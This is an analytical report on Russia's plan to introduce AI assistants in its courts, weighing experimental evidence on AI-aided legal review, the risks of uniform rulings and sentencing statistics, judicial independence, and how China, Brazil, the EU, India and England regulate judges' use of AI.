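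Even a strictly balanced summary can mislead. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI summaries made polarised online discussions look balanced. If four witnesses say the contractor finished on 11 June and one says 1 June, the sentence "the witnesses disagree about the date" is neutral and accurate, but it leaves out the four-to-one split. A judge may have good reason to believe the one witness, but needs to know about the split to decide that.

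None of these readers was a judge. Unlike a judge, a shopper has no duty to examine evidence, no opposing lawyers to point out what the summary missed, and no ruling to write. These experiments show how a summary could influence a judge, but their effect sizes are weak evidence of how much it would.

### What happened when lawyers and judges used AI

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for routine debt cases. In a default judgment, a creditor wins because the debtor never responded. The court still has to check that the documents meet the legal requirements, much as a Russian justice of the peace does before issuing a court order.

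The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. The students then had up to ten minutes for each of 12 real debt files from Los Angeles, which averaged about 55 pages. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and showed the passages behind its answer.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6%, and 26% faster. The table shows the share of defective files they correctly rejected.

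| Type of defect | Number | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment altogether | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should reduce the sum | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| The creditor can correct it | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The numbers are small, with a gain of one file in the first row and six in the second. Students with the assistant also wrongly rejected fewer files over the most serious type of defect.

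Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, though some followed wrong recommendations on points that students without AI got right. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements. That difference could be due to chance, but it would be surprising if they had just copied its answers.

This is good evidence that AI can improve legal checking, though the task suits it unusually well. Whether a file contains a signed declaration is a narrow question with an answer on a particular page, unlike the question of whether the engineer or the certificate is more reliable. The assistant helped accuracy least when students compared the sum in the creditor's request with the sum in the claim, where they had only a small part of the file to search even without it.

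Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students work on legal complaints with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the original text, both, or neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30% without lowering the quality of the work. The summary changed neither time nor quality, and using both saved less time than highlighting alone. The Russian courts plan much more than a one-sentence summary, and a longer one might do better. But a judge who reads highlighted text is still reading the original document, which makes highlighting attractive if the aim is to preserve the judge's own view of the evidence.

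AI can also leave people better prepared to think for themselves. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial by four University of Minnesota professors in which about 100 law students worked through a client's problem. Those who used AI to pull together the legal sources did that task 50–70% better than the others. They also did better on the next task, when nobody was allowed to use AI. In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise a memo, which often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse.

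That last result is a reason for concern about giving every judge the same drafting tool. The tool may help an inexperienced judge but lead one who has already reasoned the case through to accept revisions that make the ruling worse.

### A trial with 1,559 judges

Only one of these experiments studied judges at work. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani laws and rulings, and training in how to use it. Another received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course.

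In the median district, where about a fifth of judges had received the chatbot JudgeGPT and the specific training, courts resolved 6.3% more cases and the appeal rate did not rise. But if the whole increase came from the trained judges, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases, which is hard to believe when they sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week. The court records cover districts and not individual judges, so the estimate is less reliable than it would seem from the number of judges.

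The chat logs are better evidence about independence. In nearly 60% of the prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an opinion while providing little input.

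These judges asked a machine to decide even though they knew that they remained responsible for their rulings, and many had just taken a course that stressed checking. A rule that the human decides clearly doesn't prevent such requests. The requests don't prove that the judges followed the answers, and some judges may have wanted a second opinion, as they might from a colleague.

The stable appeal rate is weak evidence that the rulings stayed sound. A losing party may not know that the judge relied on AI, or may not be able to afford an appeal. Reversals would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for meaningful figures.

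The researchers also had a language model compare rulings that the same judge wrote before and after the trial. It preferred the later ruling about 59% of the time for judges who had the chatbot and specific training, and 42% of the time for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers together agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, so the measure has some value. But it measures the quality of the written opinion, and a well-written opinion can still rely on an incorrect fact, such as a wrong date.

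### The less time, the less checking

The courts that most want to save time have the least time to check an AI summary. Suppose a file has 300 pages and the summary makes 60 factual statements, each with a link. Reading the file at a page a minute takes five hours. Reading the summary takes ten minutes, and checking every statement at two minutes each takes another two hours, so a careful judge saves almost three hours. But a judge who has only one hour can read the summary and check 25 statements, and has to trust the other 35.

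Court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each default judgment. At their average speeds in the experiment, students took just under six minutes to check the seven requirements without AI and a little over four minutes with it, so even with AI they were slightly slower than the court's staff are now. If a court responded to the tool by cutting the time per case, its staff would probably check less than the students did, and the accuracy gain could disappear.

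However, judges in such a court don't read everything even without AI. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment. Six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had granted all 92. An assistant that flags even half of such defects would help debtors there.

The same may be true of Russia's justices of the peace, who average at most about half an hour per case. For court orders, AI is probably best used to warn the justice about applications that look defective. If it misses a defect, the justice is no worse off than without it, unless he or she takes the lack of a warning as approval. A summary of a long contested case is riskier because it replaces reading the judge might otherwise have done.

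### Krasnov's answer

Krasnov told Kommersant in October that, to address the risk, judges must be able to disagree with the software and give reasons. The Russian State University of Justice, which trains judges, has added practical exercises to its programme.

In one exercise, a party submits a video made or altered with AI, and the judge has to decide what needs checking, what to ask an expert, and how to assess the video together with the other evidence, according to Vesti. In another, the judge looks for errors in a legal position that an AI system has proposed. Krasnov also wants separate digital skills programmes for different types of proceedings, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported.

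The video exercise is useful but trains a different skill. Judges expect a party to present evidence that helps its case, and they can hear the other side challenge it. But the parties may never see an assistant's summary, in which case they can't challenge it.

The exercise on flawed legal positions is much closer to the problem, but judges in a class know they are looking for errors. In court, the assistant may be right 20 times in a row before it makes a serious mistake, and by then the judge has good reason to trust it. A more realistic exercise would give judges mostly correct outputs without telling them how many are wrong. It should also include summaries that leave out an important document.

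There is some evidence that training changes how judges use AI. In Pakistan, the specific training consisted of six 90-minute lectures and practical assignments. Judges who took it used JudgeGPT more than those who took the general course, but a smaller share of their use was for open legal questions, on which the model is more likely to hallucinate. The study did not test whether training helped judges notice wrong answers, and press reports on the Lebedev university's exercises give no results on this either.

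Krasnov's demand for reasons could also encourage judges to agree with the software. If they have to explain each disagreement but can accept a suggestion with a click, agreeing is less work, which matters to a judge with hundreds of cases a month. The court could avoid this by requiring a short reason either way, such as "I accept 1 June because the site manager confirmed it in court". This would take a minute or so for each disputed fact and give a higher court something to review.

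### What has worked in tests

The safeguard with the most direct support is having judges form a view before they see the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues had 150 Spanish laypeople assess the guilt of three defendants from witness testimony. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Participants were less accurate when they saw the wrong assessment before giving their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards. Both groups had already read the testimony, so reading the file first may not be enough. Judges may also need to commit to a provisional view.

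A court could set up the software so that the summary opens only after the judge has read the claim, the response and the main documents, and has written down the disputed facts and a provisional view of each. If the summary mentioned a document the judge had missed, the judge could revise these notes. This would use up part of the time the summary was meant to save. A judge can also hold too firmly to a provisional view, so the judge would have to treat it as a draft.

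In the Minnesota study, by contrast, students who began with AI did better afterwards. Both findings can be true if the AI in Minnesota mostly gave students good material, since Agudo and colleagues deliberately supplied a wrong answer. The tasks also differed: the Minnesota students were putting together legal sources, while the Spanish participants were judging guilt. It may make sense to let judges consult AI early on the law but only later on disputed facts.

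Showing sources beside each statement also has good support, though Worledge and colleagues did not compare their assistant with a version without citations. They chose this design because earlier studies had found that explanations of an AI's reasoning can make people more likely to accept its errors, while evidence they can check tends to have the opposite effect. Their software extracts quotations from the file, confirms that each one is there, and only then writes its answer. The citations Kunev promised would be most useful if they worked this way and opened the original page at the right passage.

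Auditing a sample shows whether judges are checking in practice. For the Los Angeles audit, at least three trained research assistants independently reviewed each of 188 files, and the majority view counted. At about 14 minutes per review, this took at least 130 hours. The audit found that 4% of the judgments should never have been granted and another 10% were for too much money. The court's own records would not have revealed these errors.

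In a Russian audit, a random sample of cases would contain few serious AI errors. If the assistant makes a serious error in 5% of cases, a sample of 200 will include only about ten, too few to tell whether judges catch half of such errors or nearly all of them. The court could get a clearer answer by planting errors in the summaries of closed cases, giving those cases to judges under their normal time limits, and counting how many of the errors end up in the draft rulings.

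## What would more uniform rulings mean in Russian courts?

More uniform rulings would help people whose cases now end differently because of where they live. They would also give the Supreme Court more control over other judges, and they could entrench existing habits, such as acquitting very few defendants.

### The case for uniformity

In November 2025, ten months before he presented the AI plan in New Delhi, Krasnov called inconsistent rulings the main problem of the Russian courts. According to Goble (2025) in *Most Serious Problem of Russian Courts is that They are Arranged So*, he said the logic of verdicts in one place often conflicted with the logic of verdicts elsewhere, which led to more appeals and weakened the courts' authority.

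In his annual report, which Russia's Supreme Court published in February, Krasnov gave the example of regions that differ in how they interpret the rules on social benefits for people serving in the war against Ukraine. He called this unacceptable. Two soldiers with the same service record could receive different benefits in different regions, which is hard to defend as fair.

Krasnov blamed part of the problem on workload, saying that judges often treat mass categories of cases superficially as a direct result of having too many of them. A justice of the peace with 20 minutes for a case may never look up the Supreme Court's position. A tool that finds it in seconds would make rulings more uniform just by showing the justice the rule.

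Krasnov said AI could also spot regions where courts apply the same rule differently in similar circumstances, Российская газета reported. It is hard to establish that the circumstances are similar. Suppose courts in one region reduce the penalty in 70 of every 100 cases in which a business asks for it, and courts in another do so in only 30. The second region may look stricter only because its contracts mostly set lower penalties, which gives courts less reason to reduce them. If the software compared only contracts with a penalty of 0.1% a day, the gap might narrow to 52 and 48.

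Kunev's plan to group the reasons for reversals, which RAPSI reported, could spare later parties an appeal, but the possible gain is modest. According to Krasnov's report, higher courts change or overturn no more than 5% of rulings, so a cut of 15–20% would bring the share down to around 4%. A low share is also weak evidence of consistency, because if two courts decide the same question in opposite ways and neither loser appeals, both rulings stand.

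Elena Galyashina, a professor and department head at Kutafin Moscow State Law University, told Vesti that the Concept was a "very progressive decision". She was referring mainly to the time people lose in court offices when they file a claim or collect a ruling, and said AI should take over such routine work at every stage of a case. She also said the Concept preserves the judge's key role and addresses the fears of citizens and judges.

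Uniformity could matter even more than speed to people without lawyers. A court may reduce an excessive penalty owed by a private borrower without being asked, whereas in a dispute between businesses it needs a request. Borrowers without a lawyer to tell them about this rule depend on the judge to remember it, so an assistant that brings it up in every such case would help them most.

Other lawyers who commented also supported the plan, with reservations. Maxim Devyatyarov told RT that AI could reduce judges' workload by handling routine tasks but could not fully replace their work. Lawyers who spoke to Business FM called AI a good helper but were concerned about personal data.

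### Who decides what uniform means

Under Article 120 of the Constitution, judges are independent and answer only to the Constitution and federal law. By contrast, Krasnov said in his February report that justice must rest on the law and the practice of the Supreme Court. He said he began pursuing uniformity as soon as he took office, by substantially strengthening the Supreme Court's role.

Several of his measures do not involve AI. He ordered staff to track how lower courts carry out the Plenum's resolutions, and told Supreme Court judges to monitor lower courts' rulings more actively. Judges of regional courts now do their internships only at the Supreme Court, and he said this also helps the Supreme Court assess the regions' personnel. At present, a district judge who departs from a Supreme Court position may hear nothing more about it if neither party appeals. An AI assistant that compared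 every draft with those positions would flag the departure before the judge signed, and the log might preserve a record of it.

A judge can have good reasons to depart from the Supreme Court's position. The Court may have written its explanation before a new kind of dispute appeared, or its general rule may produce an absurd result in an unusual case. Lower courts usually meet such problems first. If the software leads them all to follow the existing position, the disagreements that Krasnov wants AI to find will no longer appear in the rulings. The Supreme Court could keep a record of these disagreements by letting judges mark a position as doubtful without penalty, even when they follow it.

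Central control also determines which law the software leaves out. Russia left the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights in 2022. Krasnov, who calls that court politicised, reported that the Supreme Court had removed explanations based on treaties Russia has withdrawn from. He told judges not to cite those treaties in their reasons. A model that works only from the current explanations would be unlikely to mention the removed standards, even where the Russian Constitution protects a similar right.

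But the Supreme Court's position is sometimes more protective of suspects than local practice. Krasnov said that courts still grant a very high share of investigators' requests to hold suspects in custody, and that judges often just "stamp" these decisions, especially when the grounds for extending detention have not changed for a year. The Supreme Court has recommended wider use of house arrest, except for serious crimes. If an assistant flagged a justification copied from a year earlier, the suspect could have a better chance of going home.

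The same example shows why the choice of training material matters. A model trained on the Supreme Court's recommendations would learn that detention needs fresh reasons, while one trained on thousands of ordinary detention orders would learn how judges usually avoid giving them. Krasnov said the pilot models are learning from both legal positions and rulings that set a pattern for others, so outsiders would need to know which rulings the court selected.

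### What the acquittal rate measures

The acquittal rate was about 0.3% in the first half of 2026, according to Judicial Department statistics that РБК reported in November. There are at least two ways to calculate this rate, and they give different figures for 2017.

That year, courts acquitted 2,900 of the 957,900 people who faced trial, according to The Moscow Times (2018), which cited Vyacheslav Lebedev, then the Supreme Court's chairman. That is an acquittal rate of 0.30%. Courts convicted about 744,000 people, and most of the others probably had their cases closed without a verdict, for example because they had settled with the victim. The acquittal rate is 0.39% if one counts only convictions and acquittals.

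It is unclear which method produced the 2026 figure. Courts convicted 161,100 men and 41,600 women in the first half of the year, according to Коммерсантъ's *Число осужденных мужчин снизилось на 50% за десять лет* (2026). About 610 people were acquitted in those six months if 0.3% is the share of verdicts, and more if it is the share of everyone who faced trial. A careful comparison would also have to separate acquittals by trial courts from those that were upheld on appeal.

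The lower figure of 0.15%, or one defendant in 670, comes from Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Guilty-oriented justice* (2023). The two figures may not cover the same group, so they don't show that acquittals have doubled since then.

Neither figure measures how many innocent people Russian courts convict. Many defendants admit the charge, and a special procedure then lets the court skip most of the evidence. Still, guilt alone does not easily explain the rate. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that defendants have a better chance in three kinds of cases: charges against law enforcement officers, jury trials, and private prosecutions, in which the victim brings the case. Some difference is expected in jury trials because defendants who choose a jury usually contest the charge, but the result also seems to depend on who brings the case, who the defendant is and who decides the verdict.

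In September the Supreme Court prepared a plan for joint panels of citizens and professional judges in jury trials, Moscow 24 reported. Jurors currently decide on guilt without the judge. If judges joined their deliberations, jury verdicts might become more like those in other courts, which would probably mean fewer acquittals.

A program that predicted "guilty" for every verdict in 2017 would have been right 99.6% of the time without using any evidence. A drafting model could likewise match almost all past verdicts and still be useless for a defendant with a good alibi. The court should therefore test the model separately on cases that ended in acquittal, and count how often it identifies the evidence that persuaded the judge.

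A model trained on legal positions would not necessarily reproduce the low acquittal rate, since those positions include the presumption of innocence. The risk is greater if the model is trained on verdicts or suggests the likely outcome of a case. Even a neutral search for similar rulings may return almost nothing but convictions, because acquittals are so rare.

According to Goble, the lawyer and rights activist Dmitry Agranovsky replied to Krasnov in November 2025 that the courts' main problem was "the virtual absence of adversarial proceedings between the prosecution and the defense". He said officials see acquittals as a flaw and try to minimise them, and he called the courts' other problems cosmetic. If he is right, software that narrows the gap between the strictest and most lenient courts will not fix the weakness of the defence.

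### How independent are the judges?

The president appoints most federal judges. Since constitutional amendments in 2020, he can also ask the upper house of parliament to dismiss judges of the Supreme Court and of the appeal and cassation courts. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Olga Kudeshkina's freedom of expression. Kudeshkina, a Moscow judge, had lost her post after saying publicly that her court's president had pressured her in a criminal case. Mariana Katzarova, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in Russia, described a lack of judicial independence in her first report, in 2023.

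Kudeshkina's complaint matters for the AI plan because she said the pressure came from her own court's leadership. A closed network can keep out hackers and foreign companies, but the people who run it are also the judges' superiors.

Judges can face prosecution too. In 2025, investigators asked the High Qualification Collegium of Judges, the body that protects judges from unjustified charges, for permission to open cases against 23 judges. It approved every request, according to TASS's *In 2025, Investigative Committee received approval to prosecute 23 judges* (2026). The requests may all have been well founded, but we can't tell without knowing the charges. Even so, the approvals give judges reason to worry about ruling against investigators.

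None of these criticisms is about the Concept. The European court's ruling, Katzarova's first report and the Novaya Gazeta Europe article are years older, and Agranovsky also spoke before the plan existed. It is unclear whether an international body has commented on it since September.

The lawyers who commented on the plan mostly discussed the software. Sergei Okhotin, who heads the Centre for International Law, came closest to addressing judicial independence. He told RT in November that judges must keep their independence in making decisions and that AI should not replace them in assessing evidence. Judges also need independence from the Supreme Court, which is harder to discuss on Russian state media.

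### Sentencing as a test case

Uniformity is both most attractive and most dangerous in sentencing. Two people who commit the same burglary with the same record should not get very different sentences just because they had different judges. But Article 60 of the Criminal Code requires the court to consider each offender's personality, any mitigating and aggravating circumstances, and the effect of the sentence on the offender's family.

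The planned system would show the judge how courts have ruled in similar cases. Kunev said a sentence is not justified just because it is common, so the judge must still assess the circumstances and the offender in each case. This is the right principle, but the judge will read the statistics before applying it, and they can make one sentence look normal.

Suppose a first-time offender has burgled a flat, and the system finds ten similar cases. In six, the court suspended the sentence. In the other four, it imposed prison terms of one, two, two and three years. The system could accurately report that the average prison term was two years, or that most offenders did not go to prison. Reporting only the average would make two years in prison look like the starting point, while reporting only the majority outcome would make any prison term look harsh. A list of all ten outcomes, with the main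 facts of each case, would be fairer than either.

Repeated use could also create agreement among judges. Suppose four judges would have chosen one, two, two and three years, and each moves halfway towards the displayed average of two years. They now impose one and a half, two, two and two and a half years. The average is unchanged, but the gap between the shortest and longest terms has halved to one year. When the system adds these sentences to its data, the next judge sees a narrower range, and a one-year term looks more unusual. This happens even if two years was far too long.

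Politically motivated cases show how much it could matter which years an AI assistant searches. The average prison term in such cases rose from seven years in 2023 to eight years and seven months in 2024, and to 11 years in the first five months of 2026, according to Поддержка политзаключенных. Мемориал (2026), a project that supports political prisoners. The project decides which cases to include, and the mix of charges may have changed, so the averages do not prove that judges now punish the same act more severely. But if the assistant searched only recent cases, the longer terms would look normal, and more uniform rulings would then mean longer terms from judges who had not yet increased theirs.

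Krasnov reported that courts sent only 26% of the people convicted in 2025 to prison, and he wants judges to show mercy where they can. The software could support that aim by showing judges how often courts chose alternatives to prison and prompting them to consider those alternatives first. This would still be an attempt to influence sentences, though a more humane one.

### Checking Kunev's two assurances

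Kunev also says the court will analyse trends and not judge an individual's work by one indicator. Court leaders already use such indicators to discuss performance. In July, a deputy chairman of the Krasnodar regional court reported that the "quality" of criminal cases across the region was 96.3%, according to Российская газета's *Суды Кубани рассмотрели почти 10 тысяч уголовных дел за полгода* (2026). The figure is probably the share of rulings that higher courts left unchanged, since Krasnov's report also measures the quality of judges' work by reversals. The same calculation is easy to do for one judge.

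A judge who knows this has an incentive to choose the sentence an appeal court is least likely to change. If the appeal judges see the same statistics, that sentence will usually be close to the average. How common a sentence is would then influence the outcome, even if no verdict cited the statistics and nobody compiled a rating from the AI log.

Galyashina told Vesti that the system must be transparent and record every interaction. If only the Supreme Court can read those records, no one else can use them to check Kunev's assurances. The table shows what would make outside checks possible.

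| Assurance | What the court would have to publish | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency does not justify a sentence | The rules for selecting similar cases, and examples of what the judge sees | Whether the display favours one outcome |
| Frequency does not justify a sentence | Anonymised sentences and case facts from before and after the tool's introduction | Whether judges moved towards the displayed figures |
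| Frequency does not justify a sentence | Results of appeals against sentences inside and outside the displayed range | Whether higher courts treat an unusual sentence as an error |
| No assessment by a single indicator | Who can read the log, and whether they can sort it by judge | Whether court leaders could build a rating |
| No assessment by a single indicator | Every indicator used in decisions on promotion and discipline | Whether disagreeing with the software can harm a career |

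To compare sentences fairly, researchers would need details such as previous convictions and whether the defendant admitted guilt. Otherwise, a change in the kinds of cases could look like an effect of the software. Researchers would also need figures from regions that did not yet have the tool.

Official statistics have recently become less complete. Fontanka, a St Petersburg news site, reported in October that the Judicial Department had left several dozen articles of the Criminal Code out of its summary table for 2025, including those on treason, terrorist attacks and desertion. The missing articles cover a growing part of the courts' work. Courts convicted more than 1,200 people on terrorism charges in the first half of 2026, according to Радио Свобода's *Более 1200 россиян осудили за "терроризм" в 2026 году*. Military courts, which try desertion and many terrorism cases, convicted 9,700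 men in those six months, 41% more than a year earlier, Коммерсантъ reported.

If the sentencing tool covers these offences, judges could see patterns that nobody outside the courts can verify. The court may argue that some of the cases involve state secrets, but that is no reason to withhold figures on burglary. An outside check could therefore begin with ordinary offences in the first regions to use the tool.

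## How do other countries' courts draw the line?

In New Delhi, Krasnov proposed that the BRICS courts set up a standing working group on AI in justice, agree on shared ethical principles, hold regular exchanges and training for judges and court staff, and adopt a common policy of not depending on technology outside their control. According to Russia's Supreme Court, the principles would cover the judge's independence, the parties' right to know the grounds of a ruling, and a ban on leaving the final judgment to an algorithm.

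Every tool in the Concept would be compatible with these principles. An assistant could summarise the warehouse file, rank the contradictions and write a complete argument for 1 June, and the judge would still make the final judgment by signing. The right to know the grounds of a ruling entitles the customer to read why the court preferred the certificate, but not to learn that software wrote the explanation.

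### What became of the BRICS proposals

The forum is not known to have adopted any of Krasnov's proposals. The host court's report, Supreme Court of India's *Day-Two of Deliberations at the BRICS Chief Justices’ Forum in New Delhi* (2026), lists a session on AI and the judiciary but no agreed text or working group. Its one sentence on Krasnov's speech is about cooperation and a multipolar world. Krasnov's own court, which had good reason to announce a success, reported only that he had made the proposals.

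Both reports date from 5 September, the day before the forum ended, so the judges may have agreed on something afterwards. The forum's 2024 meeting in Sochi closed with a joint statement, according to China Daily's *BRICS Chief Justices Forum closes, issues joint statement* (2024). No such statement from New Delhi had been found by early December.

General principles should be fairly easy to agree on. The BRICS+ Heads of Prosecution Services (2025) adopted a declaration on AI in justice at an online meeting on 16 September 2025, when Krasnov was still Russia's Prosecutor General. Exchanges are even easier, because any two courts can arrange them without the rest, and Krasnov wanted to begin without waiting for formal approval. The Pioneer's *CJI pushes BRICS to build stronger justice ties* (2026) reported that India's chief justice, Surya Kant, had already discussed AI and professional exchanges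 in his meetings with the visiting delegations.

Krasnov wanted the working group to share court practice, methods and risk assessments, according to RAPSI. But if each country runs its own model on a closed network, the courts cannot easily test one another's software. Each court could instead run the same invented case file, with contradictions planted in it, through its own assistant in its own language, and publish how many the software found.

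### What Krasnov found in China

Krasnov soon pursued the same aims with China. On 21 October he signed a cooperation agreement in Beijing with Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, and proposed a joint programme for 2027–2028 that would include AI in court proceedings, RAPSI reported. He also asked China's justice ministry to share its experience with AI, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service. In Shanghai, the High People's Court showed him examples of AI in use, but RAPSI did not specify them.

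Krasnov said a set of Chinese rules on AI in court proceedings marked the end of uncontrolled development of neural networks. It is unclear which rules he meant, but the newest were in an opinion that the Supreme People's Court published on 7 September. Its 24 articles cover how judges should decide lawsuits about AI, such as those over deepfakes or self-driving car accidents, according to the court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). They do not cover judges' own use of AI to prepare rulings.

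China's main rules on this come from an opinion on AI in the courts that the Supreme People's Court issued in December 2022. Under the opinion, AI may never replace a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and judges may use AI output only for reference. Within those limits, the court encourages almost everything planned in the Russian Concept, including tools that review evidence, find similar cases, and draft and check legal documents. The opinion therefore permits AI to analyse evidence, but it does not define where analysis ends and assessment begins.

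The Chinese opinion lets users, including judges, refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time. Press accounts of the Russian plan do not mention a similar protection. In Russia, a judge who chose to work without the assistants would count against the target of 95% regular use. The court could avoid this by instead counting how many judges have working access to the tools and letting each judge decide how often to use them.

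The opinion also supports software that warns when a ruling deviates from those in similar cases, and it lists this under court management rather than help for judges. A tool for finding similar cases can therefore easily become one for supervising judges. France, by contrast, made it a crime in 2019 to reuse judges' names from published rulings to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide.

Shanghai also has one of the oldest systems for checking evidence. Its High People's Court began building the "206 system" for criminal cases in 2017, and the city's police, prosecutors and courts share it. The software checks whether a file contains the evidence expected for a given charge and looks for defects and contradictions. Police who are warned before trial can correct an honest mistake, but they can also ask a witness to change a statement to match another, and the defence may never learn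 that the two differed. Russia's tool would be safer for defendants in this respect because it would look for contradictions only after a case reaches court.

### China's rules in preparation

Zhang has become more openly cautious. In March he warned China's parliament that relying on algorithms could compromise fairness in court, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). In November his court held two meetings on a draft opinion on AI that assists judges. The court reported in *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* ("Judges lead, technology assists, quality and efficiency improve", 2026) that some intermediate and lower courts are already trying out the language model it developed, on an internal network. It said the trial had produced results but gave no figures.

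China trained the model on laws, official interpretations and a large number of cases from courts throughout the country, whereas Kunev wants the Russian system to work only with verified Supreme Court decisions. The Chinese material will cover far more of the everyday questions that reach a district judge, but it will also include any bad habits in how judges answer them.

Participants in the Chinese meetings agreed that courts must put quality first and never pursue efficiency alone. Officials from other state bodies suggested ethical testing before the software is used, monitoring while it runs, and an objective evaluation afterwards. They also asked the court to put the red lines and the list of prohibited uses in a separate chapter. The draft therefore apparently contains some, but the court's report does not list them. According to 法治日报 (Legal Daily), one participant wanted the court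 to consult more front-line judges.

### Where other rules place evidence and drafting

Almost every court that writes rules on AI begins by promising that AI will help judges, not replace them. The Concept makes this promise, and Richard Niall, chief justice of the Australian state of Victoria, used nearly the same words when the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) issued guidelines in May. The Philippine Supreme Court prefers to call the technology "augmented intelligence", according to the Inquirer's *SC: AI must only help, 'not replace,' human judgment* (2026). Its framework also covers the companies that supply the tools, according to a database at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes. Because the promise is so common, comparing which tasks each set of rules restricts is more informative.

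Brazil comes closest to separating the analysis of evidence from its assessment. Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, sorts the courts' AI systems by risk. Assessing whether evidence is adequate and how much weight it deserves is high risk, especially if the result could directly influence the ruling. So is concluding how the law applies to specific facts. A court may still use AI for these tasks, but it must assess the system's impact and then audit and monitor it.

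In Brazil, transcription counts as low risk if a person reviews the text. Writing supporting text for a ruling also counts as low risk, as long as the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. In the warehouse dispute, software could write up the reasons for 11 June at low risk once the judge had chosen that date. Software that recommended the date by weighing the certificate against the letter would be high risk.

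Brazil's risk categories work best when a system's influence on the evidence is visible, which makes summaries their weak point. A court would probably treat a summary as low risk because it looks like supporting text. Yet a summary that omits the engineer's letter could affect the outcome more than a high-risk tool that openly recommends 1 June, because with the tool the judge at least knows there is a recommendation to question.

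The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, draws the line earlier. It classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Most of the planned Russian tools fit that description. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it and disregard its output. The Act also requires that the people overseeing the system be able to stay aware of automation bias.

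AI that poses no significant risk is exempt, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. A program that lists the two completion dates with links to the documents might qualify, but one that explains why the certificate is more convincing would not, because it interprets the facts. A summary might or might not qualify. The developer decides first and has an interest in classifying its summaries as preparatory, but it must document its reasons if it treats the system as exempt.

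These high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply. A court in the EU could therefore introduce an assistant at the same time as Russia and use it for years before the full requirements applied.

In India, the strictest published rule comes from the state of Kerala. In July 2025 its High Court issued a policy that forbids district courts from using AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment under any circumstances. Judges and staff may use approved tools for permitted purposes, but they must check the results carefully and face disciplinary action for breaking the rules. A few months later the High Court told trial courts to transcribe witness testimony with an AI program called Adalat AI.

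Kerala's ban on using AI to make findings is easy to understand but harder to apply to summaries, because a judge may copy a sentence from a summary into the ruling as a finding. The policy also requires courts to record each use of AI and how a person verified the result, so an inspector could compare the assistant's wording with the judge's.

India may soon have national rules on AI in courts. Its Supreme Court has released a preliminary draft that would govern the adoption and oversight of AI in every court in the country, according to DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026). The draft allows administrative uses and bans AI from core judicial decision-making, according to IAS Gyan's *SUPREME COURT DRAFT AI RULES 2026 EXPLAINED*, a guide for civil service exam candidates. This division resembles Kerala's, and it also does not settle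 whether AI may summarise cases, because a summary is neither office administration nor a decision. It is unclear whether the court has adopted the draft since June.

The table compares the rules now on paper with the Russian plan. The EU entries describe what will apply from December 2027.

| Rules | Summarising a case | Analysing evidence | Drafting findings | Record or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
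| China, 2022 opinion | Allowed as an aid | Encouraged | Allowed, for reference only | Courts explain what each tool does and its limits |
| Kerala, 2025 policy | Only with an approved tool, and the judge checks | Only with an approved tool, and no findings | Banned | Courts record each use |
| Brazil, 2025 resolution | Probably low risk | High risk if the tool weighs evidence | Low risk if the judge decides first, otherwise high | Automatic internal record, mention in the ruling optional |
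| EU AI Act | High risk unless exempt | High risk unless exempt | High risk | Logs, and a duty to inform people |
| Russia's Concept | Planned | Planned | Planned, but unclear who chooses the disputed facts | Internal log, no public promise to tell the parties |

On paper, Russia is closest to China. Brazil and the EU mostly do not forbid these tools, but they require more checks as a tool gets closer to assessing the facts. Russia's safeguards, as Kunev has described them, apply in much the same way to a transcript and to a draft ruling.

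### Who finds out that the judge used AI

Judges in Brazil may choose whether to disclose in a ruling that generative AI helped to write it, but the court's system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The court can use this record to study its own practice, but the record does little for a party who wants to challenge a ruling and does not know that AI was involved.

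The EU will give people more information. An organisation that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell them so. The Act also lets a person ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision with legal effects. An individual debtor could benefit from both rights, but a company like the customer in the warehouse dispute probably could not rely on the duty to inform, because that duty protects natural persons.

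English judges have no general duty to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, according to the judiciary's guidance. The guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task for AI, provided the judge makes sure the summary is accurate, but recommends against using AI for legal research or analysis. This is nearly the reverse of Krasnov's priorities, since comparing rulings with the Supreme Court's legal positions is central to the Russian plan.

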